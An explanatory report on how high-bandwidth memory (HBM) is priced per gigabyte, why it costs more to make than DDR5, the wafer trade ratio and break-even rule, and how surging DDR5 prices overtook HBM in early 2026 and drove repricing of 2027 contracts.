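# The price of high-bandwidth memory per gigabyte and its premium over conventional DRAM

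## How HBM is priced and why it costs more to make than ordinary DRAM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of DRAM, the fast working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. Manufacturers cut all DRAM from round silicon wafers as small rectangles called dies. In DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, the dies sit side by side on a module that plugs into a circuit board. In HBM, the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve dies, connects them with vertical wires, and delivers a stack that goes beside the processor in the same package. That processor is usually an AI accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models. HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4 are the generations on sale in the mid-2020s, with HBM4E to follow.

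Accelerators need HBM because, for every token (a word or part of a word) a language model writes, the chip must reread the model's weights from memory, along with a growing record of the conversation so far. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) write in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that unless memory moves data at terabytes per second, the chip spends more time waiting than computing. HBM is fast because it sends data over many wires at once. An HBM3E stack has over a thousand wires running to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. As a rough comparison, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put a 48 GB HBM4 stack at 1,638 gigabytes per second and a 64 GB DDR5 module at 51. The HBM4 stack is 32 times as fast despite its smaller capacity, so an accelerator designer cannot simply switch to DDR5 when HBM gets expensive.

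Three companies make practically all HBM. The research firm Counterpoint expects SK hynix of South Korea to ship 47 percent of the HBM sold in 2026, Samsung 32 percent and the American company Micron 20 percent, as reported in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). Nvidia is by far the largest buyer. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to still account for most of the demand in 2027, ahead of Broadcom (which buys for Google's and Meta's in-house chips) and Amazon. Suppliers and buyers keep their contracts confidential, so nearly all published prices are estimates.

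### Units, and the word "premium"

Sources quote HBM prices per gigabit ($/Gb), per gigabyte ($/GB) or per stack. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a 36 GB stack that sells for $550 costs about $15.30 per gigabyte (550 ÷ 36), or $1.91 per gigabit. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korean press forecast that the price of a 36 GB stack will rise from $600 to $1,300, which is from $16.70 to $36.10 per gigabyte, or from $2.08 to $4.51 per gigabit. Stack prices are misleading when stacks differ in capacity. A stack with eight dies of the same kind holds only 24 GB, so at $550 it would cost $22.90 per gigabyte.

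"Premium" is more misleading still, since reports use it for different quantities. Often it means HBM's price per gigabyte as a multiple of DDR5's, as in *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024), where the market-research firm TrendForce put HBM at about five times DDR5. Even this usage is imprecise. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) describes HBM3E's price as going from "four to five times higher" than server DDR5's to a gap of "one to two times". It hardly matters whether "four times higher" means four or five times the price, but a gap of "one time" could mean either the same price or double.

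Some sources use "premium" to mean the price increase from one HBM generation to the next. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) estimated that increase at 20 percent when HBM3E came out and forecast more than 30 percent for HBM4. A new generation can cost 30 percent more than the previous one even as the ratio of HBM's price to DDR5's falls, if DDR5 prices rise faster.

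Company executives tend to discuss profit rather than price. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026) reported that SK hynix's chief financial officer told investors on October 28, 2026 that the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow meaningfully in 2027. Ordinary DRAM was by then the more profitable of the two, so a narrower gap meant that HBM's relative profitability would improve. From here on, "HBM premium" means only the price multiple over DDR5.

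### Where the extra cost comes from

HBM costs more to make than ordinary DRAM partly because its dies are larger. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, reports that HBM dies are 35 to 45 percent larger than DDR5 dies of the same capacity made on the same process, so fewer fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues report a larger gap between older products. SK hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16, which makes the DDR4 85 percent denser. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections from 1,024 to 2,048, which TrendForce expects to enlarge the die again.

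Much of the lost area goes to through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that carry power and signals up the stack. To make them, the manufacturer etches holes into the wafer, fills them with metal, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, and grinds down the back until the metal shows. It then adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. Only the top die skips these steps, since nothing sits above it. Patel and colleagues call TSV tooling the main bottleneck in converting DRAM lines to HBM, and the industry now states HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity.

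The manufacturer then stacks the dies, and small losses compound with each bond. A 12-high stack has twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, so it needs twelve bonds, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 88.6 percent of 12-high stacks are good (0.99^12), compared with 92.3 percent of 8-high stacks. If the success rate per bond falls to 97 percent, only 69 percent of 12-high stacks are good, and the cost per good stack is 44 percent higher than with perfect bonding. Failures are expensive because the good dies in a failed stack are lost too. Patel and colleagues use the same formula but warn that it overstates the yield of tall stacks, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can ruin a stack after twelve.

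The base die at the bottom connects the stack to the processor and stores no data. Up to HBM3E, it was a fairly simple part made on a memory process. For HBM4, SK hynix has moved it to an advanced logic process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, while Micron makes its own, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Every stack needs one base die whatever its height, so shorter stacks spread its cost over fewer gigabytes. TrendForce therefore forecasts that 8-high HBM will cost 10 to 20 percent more per unit of capacity than 12-high, as reported by 박 (2026) in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Cost alone would explain a 10 percent difference if the fixed part of a stack cost as much as three DRAM dies. A 20 percent difference would require it to cost as much as eight, which is hard to believe, so the upper end of the forecast probably also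 reflects scarcity.

The last added cost is testing. The memory maker packages and tests each stack before handing it over for assembly beside the processor, and the dies inside must meet a strict limit on bit errors. In *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) express cost per gigabyte as the cost of a wafer divided by the product of the number of dies on it, the share that pass, and the capacity of each die. If a stricter limit cut the share that pass from 90 to 75 percent, cost per gigabyte would rise by a fifth, not counting the longer screening. The paper gives no actual pass rates, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

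Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, the older server standard, fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025. They attribute HBM's rise to the difficulty of building taller stacks from denser dies. Because prices also include profit margins, the rise is only indirect evidence that HBM has become more expensive to make.

### The trade ratio and the break-even rule

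The most important cost of HBM to a memory maker is the DDR5 it could have made instead. The trade ratio measures how many times as much wafer capacity a gigabyte of HBM uses as a gigabyte of DDR5. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the ratio at approximately three for HBM3E when both are made on the same process, and higher for HBM4. By June 2026, Micron was saying it was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) puts it at roughly three to four.

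Memory makers have an interest in a high ratio because it justifies high prices, so an independent check is useful. Combining Wu's larger die sizes with a yield 20 to 30 percent below DDR5's gives a ratio of only 1.7 to 2.1. But TrendForce put HBM3E's TSV yields at 40 to 60 percent in May 2024. With those yields, and assuming 90 percent of DDR5 dies are good, the ratio is 2.0 to 3.3.

As another check, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18 percent of the big three's DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 and supplied 8 percent of the bits. It forecasts 30 and 13 percent for 2027. These shares imply that HBM needs 2.5 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM in 2025 and 2.9 times as many in 2027. Other DRAM includes older and less dense products, so the ratio to current DDR5 should be somewhat higher, and three is a fair working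 figure.

The break-even rule follows directly. Revenue per wafer is the price per gigabit times the good gigabits on the wafer. HBM multiplies the price by the premium and divides the gigabits by the trade ratio, so:

HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DDR5 revenue per wafer = HBM premium ÷ trade ratio

The two products earn the same when the premium equals the trade ratio. At a premium of 4.5, which is about where it stood until spring 2025, and a ratio of 3, an HBM wafer earns 1.5 times as much as a DDR5 wafer. The answer depends a good deal on which trade ratio one believes:

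| HBM premium | Trade ratio 2.5 | Trade ratio 3 | Trade ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

HBM earns less profit than ordinary DRAM on the same revenue because it also requires vias, bonding, base dies and extra tests. The trade ratio counts only wafers, so it leaves out these costs. In *Five Fun HBM Facts*, the consultant Webb estimates that HBM3 costs about four times as much to make as DDR5, or 3.5 times in Webb's own model. Both figures are above the trade ratio of three, as expected once the added costs are included.

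Suppose DDR5 costs $2 per gigabyte to make and sells for $4, and take a piece of wafer that yields either 3 GB of DDR5 or 1 GB of HBM. The DDR5 brings in $12 and costs $6, leaving $6. At a premium of three the HBM also brings in $12, but it costs $7 to $8 and leaves only $4 to $5. To match DDR5's profit it would have to sell for $13 to $14, a premium of 3.25 to 3.5. In general:

premium for equal profit = trade ratio + (cost multiple − trade ratio) × (DDR5 cost ÷ DDR5 price)

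The final term shrinks as the price of DDR5 rises relative to its production cost. In a severe shortage, the premium at which HBM and DDR5 are equally profitable is therefore only slightly above the trade ratio, and revenue per wafer becomes a good guide to profit.

### Annual prices against quarterly ones

HBM suppliers and customers settle prices and volumes about a year ahead, while server DDR5 contract prices change every quarter. Talks on 2025 prices began in the second quarter of 2024, and by June Micron had contracted prices for the overwhelming majority of its 2025 supply. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025. Talks for 2027 started in the second quarter of 2026, and SK hynix had finished negotiating with its main customers by late October.

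The lead time is long partly because HBM is slow to make. Wu puts the time from starting a wafer to final packaging at over two quarters, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5. HBM must also pass each customer's validation, after which most orders for 2024 could not be cancelled. Suppliers committing specialised capacity on those terms want to know the price they will get, while buyers with an accelerator to launch want assurance that the memory will arrive.

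The premium can therefore change even when the HBM price stays the same. If HBM remains at $15 per gigabyte for the year and DDR5 doubles from $3.75 to $7.50, HBM goes from four times the DDR5 price to twice. This is roughly how DDR5 overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in early 2026. The annual price can sometimes change, however. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that suppliers had been able to reopen 2026 contracts that undervalued HBM3E.

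### What the price evidence consists of

Company disclosures are the most reliable evidence and the least specific. Micron and SK hynix tell investors when they have sold out a year's supply, whether HBM earns more or less than other DRAM, and whether margins are rising or falling, but they do not give a price per gigabyte.

TrendForce fills much of that gap with surveys. Its paid *HBM Market Outlook* tracks the price per gigabit and the output value per wafer by quarter. The figure usually quoted is an average selling price (ASP) blended across generations and customers, so it changes with the sales mix as well as with prices. If HBM3E sells at $2.40 per gigabit and HBM4 at $4.00, raising HBM4's share from 20 to 50 percent lifts the average by 18 percent with no change in either price. The estimates also change. In early October 2026, 권 reported TrendForce's blended ASP as $1.74 per gigabit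 for 2026 and $3.84 for 2027. Six weeks later, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gave $1.67 and $3.70.

Prices for a particular supplier and customer come mainly from the Korean press and bank analysts, and these sources disagree widely. 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reported that the investment bank Cantor made inquiries at a trade show in August 2026 and concluded that SK hynix was selling HBM4 to Nvidia at $32 per gigabyte, to Broadcom at $36 and to AMD at $40. Nvidia's price equals $4 per gigabit, compared with market rumors of a price in the middle or upper $2 range. In October, however, 권 reported that some of SK hynix's HBM4 had only just risen to the low $3 range after renegotiation, and cautioned that neither SK hynix nor Samsung had confirmed any of the prices in circulation. The two accounts may describe different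 customers or volumes, or they may simply conflict.

Analysts' financial models are even less direct evidence of prices, because they infer average prices from a company's revenue and an estimate of the bits it shipped. They are most useful for estimating DDR5 prices, though the estimates differ by supplier. S&P Global (2026) reported that the consensus of these models in January 2026 was that Samsung would earn $0.79 per unit of conventional DRAM in 2026 and Micron $1.06. Dividing the same HBM price by Samsung's figure would give a premium about a third higher than dividing it by Micron's.

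## 2023 to spring 2025: HBM sells for several times the price of DDR5

HBM's high premium arose in 2023, when ordinary DRAM was cheap and AI companies began buying far more HBM. DRAM makers had cut production, but inventories were still so high that TrendForce expected average prices to fall by up to 5 percent in the third quarter, with no real recovery before 2024, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp. That summer, TrendForce (2023) forecast that nearly 1.2 million AI servers would ship during the year and that HBM demand would reach 290 million gigabytes. Asia Business Daily's *Despite Semiconductor Market Slump, Positive Outlook for HBM Continues* put HBM at three to five times the price of DDR5.

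TrendForce's forecasts also yield a price per gigabyte. TechPowerUp's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023) relayed a forecast that HBM revenue would rise 127 percent to $8.9 billion in 2024, which puts 2023 revenue at about $3.9 billion. Dividing that by the forecast demand of 290 million gigabytes gives $13.50 per gigabyte. This estimate is rough because both inputs were mid-year forecasts and demand can differ from shipments. It also mostly reflects HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. Ju (2023), in *New AI Accelerator Chips Boost HBM3 and HBM3e to Dominate 2024 Market*, called HBM2E the dominant product of 2023.

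In August 2023, TrendForce did not expect HBM to become more expensive. It observed that average HBM prices tended to drift down each year because suppliers could afford to cut them to attract customers. HBM2 and HBM2E had become cheaper in 2023, and TrendForce expected HBM3 prices to hold steady in 2024.

### Demand outruns the forecasts

By May 2024, suppliers had provisionally raised their 2025 prices by 5 to 10 percent, even for HBM2E. TrendForce explained that buyers were confident enough in AI demand to accept the increase. Buyers would also pay extra for a reliable source, because some suppliers had yet to pass customers' tests for HBM3E. Zhang reported that Goldman Sachs had dropped its forecast of falling average prices and predicted increases for both 2024 and 2025, with HBM3E costing 10 to 20 percent more than HBM3. UBS forecast a 20 percent rise in the industry average price for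 2025. Part of any such rise would come from a shift in sales toward HBM3E, which TrendForce expected to make up over 80 percent of HBM demand in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*.

Micron estimated 2024 HBM revenue at about $18 billion, twice what TrendForce had forecast in August 2023. Micron put 2025 revenue at about $35 billion, up from an earlier projection of more than $25 billion, according to Castellano. The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates of HBM supply on Micron's totals for the two years. It estimates that quarterly sales rose from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $7.5 billion at the end, then dipped to $6.5 billion in early 2025. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that they bought mostly HBM2E, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, so even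 this older memory had apparently not become much cheaper.

SK hynix gained the most. HBM made up 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024, and the company expected 40 percent in the fourth, according to the results statement carried by TechPowerUp (2024). Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix's Record-Breaking Performance Hero HBM* reported that the company's HBM sales had grown by more than 70 percent from the previous quarter and more than 330 percent from a year earlier. If HBM sold for five times as much per gigabyte as the company's other DRAM, it made up only 8 percent of the gigabytes sold. If each gigabyte of HBM also took three times as much wafer area (a trade ratio of three), HBM used about a fifth of the company's DRAM wafers.

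Supply stayed tight at SK hynix and Micron, the two companies whose HBM3E had passed Nvidia's tests. SK hynix told investors in October 2024 that demand would continue to exceed supply in 2025, according to Evertiq, and Micron had by then contracted most of its 2025 output. Samsung, which had trouble qualifying its HBM3E, told investors in mid-2025 that HBM3E production was growing faster than demand and that this would affect prices, Notebookcheck reported. It also expected rising DRAM prices to narrow the profitability gap between HBM3E and conventional memory in the second half of the year.

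### How large the premium was

TrendForce's estimate of about five times DDR5 in May 2024 is the best known, and its figures for market share allow a check. It estimated that HBM would account for 5 percent of DRAM bits in 2024, up from 2 percent in 2023. TrendForce put HBM's share of DRAM revenue at 8.4 percent in 2023 and about 20.1 percent in 2024, according to TweakTown. Dividing revenue share by bit share, for HBM and for all other DRAM, gives the price multiple:

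2023: (8.4 ÷ 2) ÷ (91.6 ÷ 98) = 4.5

2024: (20.1 ÷ 5) ÷ (79.9 ÷ 95) = 4.8

Both results are close to five, although they compare HBM with all other DRAM rather than DDR5 alone. The 2023 figure is also sensitive to rounding. If the true bit share was between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, the multiple was between 3.6 and 6.0.

Other estimates vary more. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, September 2024) reports that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. Webb puts HBM3 at about six times the price of DDR5, but also gives HBM 11 percent of DRAM bits and 20 percent of DRAM revenue, which implies that it sold for about 2.0 times the price of other DRAM. The shares and the sixfold price cannot describe the same market, so the shares probably come from a later period, when DDR5 had become more expensive.

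Profit margins are another way to check the premium. In *Total Recall*, a report for the broker William Blair, Naji and Bilbao (2026) estimate gross margins of 55 to 65 percent on HBM, against 25 to 45 percent on DRAM historically. If HBM costs 3.5 times as much to make as DDR5, the lower of Webb's two estimates, then at the midpoints of both margin ranges it would sell for 5.7 times as much (3.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.40). Naji and Bilbao put the price multiple at three to four, but they were writing in January 2026, after DDR5 had become much more expensive. Their DRAM margins are historical, so they suit the earlier period better.

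DRAM prices recovered over the first three quarters of 2024 but lost momentum in the fourth, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Suppliers Must Carefully Plan Capacity To Maintain Profitability* (2024). The recovery barely reduced HBM's premium. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) still put the price of HBM3E at more than four times that of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025.

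Prices in dollars are harder to establish than the multiple. For conventional DRAM, Patel and colleagues put 16-gigabit chips, the most common kind, in the $3-per-gigabyte range over the year to September 2024. For 2025, S&P Global reported an analysts' consensus that Samsung would earn $0.36 "per bit", which is $2.90 per gigabyte if "per bit" means per gigabit. Two figures for HBM3E conflict. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 accelerator uses $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 the most likely value. TrendForce News' *Samsung Reportedly Targets HBM4 Price Parity with SK hynix* (2025) relays a report by the Korean outlet Dealsite that SK hynix sold 12-high HBM3E stacks in the mid-$300s. A price of $350 for a 36 GB stack is $9.70 per gigabyte.

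| Period | HBM, $/GB | Source and status | Conventional DRAM, $/GB | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13.50, all generations | Calculated from TrendForce and TechPowerUp; forecasts | About 3, from late 2023 | Patel and colleagues; analyst estimate |
| 2024 | About 15 | Five times the DRAM price, from TrendForce's multiple; calculated | About 3 | Patel and colleagues; analyst estimate |
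| First half of 2025 | 9.70 to 15, HBM3E | TrendForce News, press report; Epoch AI, estimate | 2.90, Samsung, whole year | S&P Global; analysts' consensus |

### Why estimates of the HBM3E price disagree

How profitable HBM was depends on whether it sold for $9.70 or $15. The lower figure is 3.4 times the price of DRAM, at $2.90, and the higher figure is 5.2 times. At a trade ratio of three, HBM would have earned 13 percent more revenue per wafer than DDR5 at the lower price, hardly enough to cover its extra costs, and 74 percent more at the higher price.

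Stack height accounts for some of the difference. The B200 carries 192 GB in eight stacks, so each is an 8-high stack of 24 GB, while the press reports concern 12-high stacks. If 8-high memory cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte than 12-high, the $9.70 would become $10.70 to $11.70. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily put 8-high HBM3E at around $300, or $12.50 per gigabyte, after suppliers had raised 2026 contract prices by about 20 percent. Without that increase, the price would have been about $250, or $10.40 per gigabyte. A price of $350 for an 8-high stack would come to $14.60 per gigabyte and resolve the discrepancy, but Notebookcheck also gives $350 as the price of a 12-layer stack.

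Differences in timing explain less of the gap. Adding the 20 percent increase for 2026 raises the price of the $350 stack to $420, or $11.70 per gigabyte. Asia Business Daily's own range for 12-high stacks at that time was $300 to $500, and even the top of that range, $13.90 per gigabyte, is just below Epoch AI's minimum. Competition from Samsung may have lowered the price of HBM3E from $15 a gigabyte early in 2025, but SK hynix's price would have had to fall by 35 percent in a year for which UBS forecast a rise and suppliers had agreed most prices in advance.

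Price differences between suppliers add to the conflict. Dealsite put Samsung's HBM3E about 30 percent below SK hynix's, and Notebookcheck put it $100 lower, at $250 a stack, or $6.90 per gigabyte. TweakTown reported a similar discount of 20 to 30 percent on memory for Nvidia's H20, an accelerator made for China. SK hynix's own price may also have been below $350. TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price* reported that HBM4 would sell for about $500, about 70 percent more than HBM3E, which implies $294 for an HBM3E stack, or $8.20 per gigabyte.

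The size of the market, however, supports the higher figure. Using its own price assumptions, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, or 90 percent of a $35 billion market. Cutting the price by a third, as from $15 per gigabyte to $10, would reduce their purchases to $21 billion. Other buyers would then have had to buy the remaining $14 billion in a year when SK hynix and Micron had sold out and export controls were holding back Chinese demand. The argument depends on Micron's market total and Epoch AI's count of accelerators, so more chips at a lower price could also fit.

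Epoch AI also checked its cost estimates against Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-off of H20 inventory in April 2025. Dividing the write-off by Epoch AI's estimated cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with separate reports of how many were stranded. This supports the estimated cost of the whole chip, but the memory price could still be wrong if an error elsewhere offsets it.

TrendForce's multiple implies a price between the two, since more than four times $2.90 is more than $11.60 per gigabyte. The press reports and the market total could both be roughly right if Nvidia negotiated about $10 for 12-high stacks while smaller customers paid considerably more. Epoch AI's price would then be too high for the B200. The evidence does not justify a narrower range than $10 to $15.

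### Whether the gap was meant to last

Ma and Patterson treat the widening gap as a long-term trend, but their figures for HBM prices (up 35 percent) and DDR4 prices (down to 54 percent of their starting level) come from very different data. The HBM series covers 2023 to 2025 but comes from a Citi report published in 2024, so its last point must be a forecast. A 35 percent rise from the $13.50 per gigabyte calculated for 2023 would put the 2025 price at about $18, higher than even Epoch AI's estimates. Citi may have overestimated the increase, or its series may have started from a lower price.

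The DDR4 series starts in 2022 and uses retail prices from the online shop Newegg. The paper's appendix lists a 32 GB kit at $92.99 in January 2022 and 32 GB of DDR4 at $49.99 in April 2025, or 0.54 times the earlier price. Adjusting for the newer product's higher speed also reproduces the paper's figure for the cost of bandwidth, which fell to 0.45 times its earlier level. The trend therefore seems to rest on two retail prices for consumer memory, neither of them for server DDR5.

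The earlier starting year also exaggerates the divergence. By December 2022, the price of 32 GB of DDR4 had already fallen to $68.99. The April 2025 price was 72 percent of that, compared with 54 percent of the price in the earlier starting year. HBM's price relative to DDR4's therefore rose by a factor of 1.9 (1.35 ÷ 0.72) over roughly the period of the HBM series, rather than 2.5 (1.35 ÷ 0.54).

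Ma and Patterson expect the divergence to continue because taller, denser stacks are difficult to make. They acknowledge that all memory prices surged in 2026 but regard this as an interruption. Their argument is a good reason to expect HBM to stay expensive but a weaker one to expect ordinary DRAM to keep getting cheaper, because they also report that quadrupling the capacity of a DRAM die, which used to take three to six years, now takes more than ten. Patel, Koch and Tanj draw the opposite lesson from the same slowdown. When denser chips no longer cut costs quickly, falling costs offset less of a price increase during a shortage, and new supply has to come from new factories. On that view, the high premium of 2023 and 2024 depended on cheap DRAM that was largely a result of the glut and could become expensive once the glut ended.

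## Spring 2025 to December 2026: DDR5 overtakes HBM and HBM contracts are repriced

When Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supply in May 2025, buyers had the stronger bargaining position. TrendForce later reported that the first HBM3E prices agreed for 2026 were well below those of 2025. In July, TrendForce's *SK hynix’s HBM4 Lead Shrinks as Rivals Close Gap* (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that competition would cut HBM prices by 10 percent in 2026. TrendForce agreed that mature products would probably get cheaper but expected HBM4 to raise the average price. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* then described a price war in HBM3E, after Samsung had passed a major customer's tests and as suppliers competed to fill their capacity.

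HBM4 sold for more than expected. TrendForce had forecast that it would cost over 30 percent more than the previous generation. In November 2025, TrendForce News relayed a report by Dealsite that SK hynix and Nvidia had settled on a price in the mid-$500s for a 12-high stack. At $550, that is $15.30 per gigabyte and 57 percent more than a $350 HBM3E stack. Dealsite put the increase in SK hynix's production costs at only about 30 percent, most of it from having TSMC make the base die. Samsung, which had been selling HBM3E at a discount of about 30 percent, wanted the same price as SK hynix for HBM4, since Nvidia needed Samsung's output too.

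By then the buyer's market was over. SK hynix had sold its memory output through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The company said OpenAI alone had asked for more than twice the world's existing HBM capacity. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) reported that the company expected supply to stay tight through 2027.

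### DDR5 prices from late 2025

The larger change was in ordinary server memory. In the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began stocking up on DDR5 for the next two years. On October 29, TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. It later projected a 43–48 percent increase for server DRAM, according to a listing by the report seller GII Research.

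TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e* put DDR5 at $0.65 per gigabit in the fourth quarter, or $5.20 per gigabyte. At that price, a 64 GB RDIMM (the standard server module) would cost $333. On February 12, 2026, the market tracker CFM put the module's contract price at $820 to $950, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). CFM also reported that server module prices had risen 80 to 120 percent in a quarter, which implies an earlier price of $370 to $530. TrendForce's lower figure probably dates from before its last upward revision. On the spot market, the module cost $2,200 to $2,500.

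Financial analysts had not expected prices this high. In January, their consensus was that SK hynix would earn $0.70 per unit of conventional DRAM in 2026, up 78 percent from 2025, according to S&P Global. If the unit is a gigabit, the February contract price of $1.60 to $1.86 was already more than twice that.

Price increases then slowed. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter for both conventional DRAM overall and server DRAM. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) explained that PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) added that a shortage of server processors had left American cloud companies with growing stocks of memory, and that multi-year agreements limited what suppliers could charge some of them. Samsung's average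 DRAM price, which includes HBM, rose 20 percent that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026). TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, according to 장's *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* (2026).

Applying these increases to CFM's February price gives a rough minimum for DDR5 later in the year. It is a minimum because it assumes flat prices in the second quarter, when they almost certainly rose. TrendForce observed in July that several suppliers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices.

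| Quarter | $/Gb | $/GB | 64 GB RDIMM | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 0.65 | 5.20 | $333 | TrendForce; estimate |
| 1Q26 | 1.60–1.86 | 12.80–14.80 | $820–950 | CFM, from GMT8 Press; contract price |
| 3Q26 | 1.81–2.19 | 14.50–17.50 | $930–1,120 | Calculated minimum |
| 4Q26 | 1.99–2.52 | 15.90–20.10 | $1,020–1,290 | Calculated minimum; forecast |

The Korean outlet Bloter reported in August that some DDR5 prices had nearly quadrupled in a year, which provides a check on these figures. Removing the 18 to 23 percent increase from TrendForce's $0.65 gives about $4.30 per gigabyte for the third quarter of 2025. Four times that is about $17, near the top of the range for the third quarter of 2026, so some buyers may have been paying close to the minimum.

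The 64 GB module is an imperfect measure of DRAM prices. In February, a 128 GB module cost $16.40 to $18.75 per gigabyte, well above the 64 GB price, and buyers began switching to smaller modules to save money. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Jun. 2026* (2026) reports that this shift caused outsized price gains for the smaller modules.

### The crossover in early 2026

In October 2025, TrendForce correctly predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in the first quarter of 2026. At the time, it expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026, but by December it forecast a slight increase for HBM3E because suppliers were renegotiating contracts. It also expected the price gap between HBM3E and server DDR5 to narrow by the end of 2026.

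The gap closed much sooner. TrendForce's latest estimate of the average HBM price in 2026 is $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.40 per gigabyte. That is 0.9 to 1.0 times CFM's February price for DDR5. SK hynix's price of $550 for an HBM4 stack was 2.9 times the price of DDR5 per gigabyte when Dealsite reported it in November, but only 1.0 to 1.2 times by February.

In June 2026, TrendForce confirmed that the 64 GB RDIMM had overtaken HBM in the first quarter, both in revenue per wafer and in profitability. At a trade ratio of three, the revenue crossover should have come slightly earlier. If HBM3E cost $10 to $15 per gigabyte in late 2025 and DDR5 cost $5.20, HBM3E was 1.9 to 2.9 times as expensive, already below the break-even level of three. TrendForce calculates revenue from die sizes, yields and prices, and may have arrived at a lower trade ratio. The exact ratio hardly mattered by February, when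 prices per gigabyte were equal and a wafer of HBM earned only about a third as much as a wafer of DDR5.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) likewise found HBM selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM while costing about three times as much to make. Bloter estimated the difference in profitability at about 40 percentage points, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). If the prices are equal and HBM costs three times as much to make, a 40-point gap implies that production costs are 20 percent of the price for DDR5 and 60 percent for HBM, leaving profit margins of 80 and 40 percent.

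These margins are plausible. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* gives Micron's operating margin as 80 percent in the latest quarter as of July 2026 and estimates 71 percent for Samsung's memory business. DDR5's profit advantage is much larger per wafer than per dollar of sales, because a wafer yields more gigabytes of DDR5 than of HBM. If both products sell for $15 per gigabyte, and a piece of wafer yields either 3 GB of DDR5 or 1 GB of HBM, the DDR5 earns a profit of $36 (3 × $15 × 0.8) and the HBM earns $6 ($15 × 0.4).

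### How suppliers used the crossover

Annual contracts had kept HBM prices from following DDR5 upward. When talks on 2027 began in the second quarter of 2026, suppliers could ask for several quarters of increases at once and point out that every wafer they made into HBM was costing them money. SK hynix told investors in July that it considered ordinary DRAM prices and opportunity costs when setting HBM prices, along with technical complexity and value to the customer (Song and Choi, 2026, *Next Year's HBM Price Negotiations on Track*).

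The threat to make less HBM was credible because suppliers had already begun to act on it. In November 2025, Dealsite reported that Samsung would put more emphasis on general-purpose DRAM than on HBM in 2026. A month later, TrendForce observed that some suppliers were shifting capacity toward DDR5. TrendForce expected suppliers to decide how to split their 2027 wafers between HBM and other DRAM based on the HBM prices they obtained.

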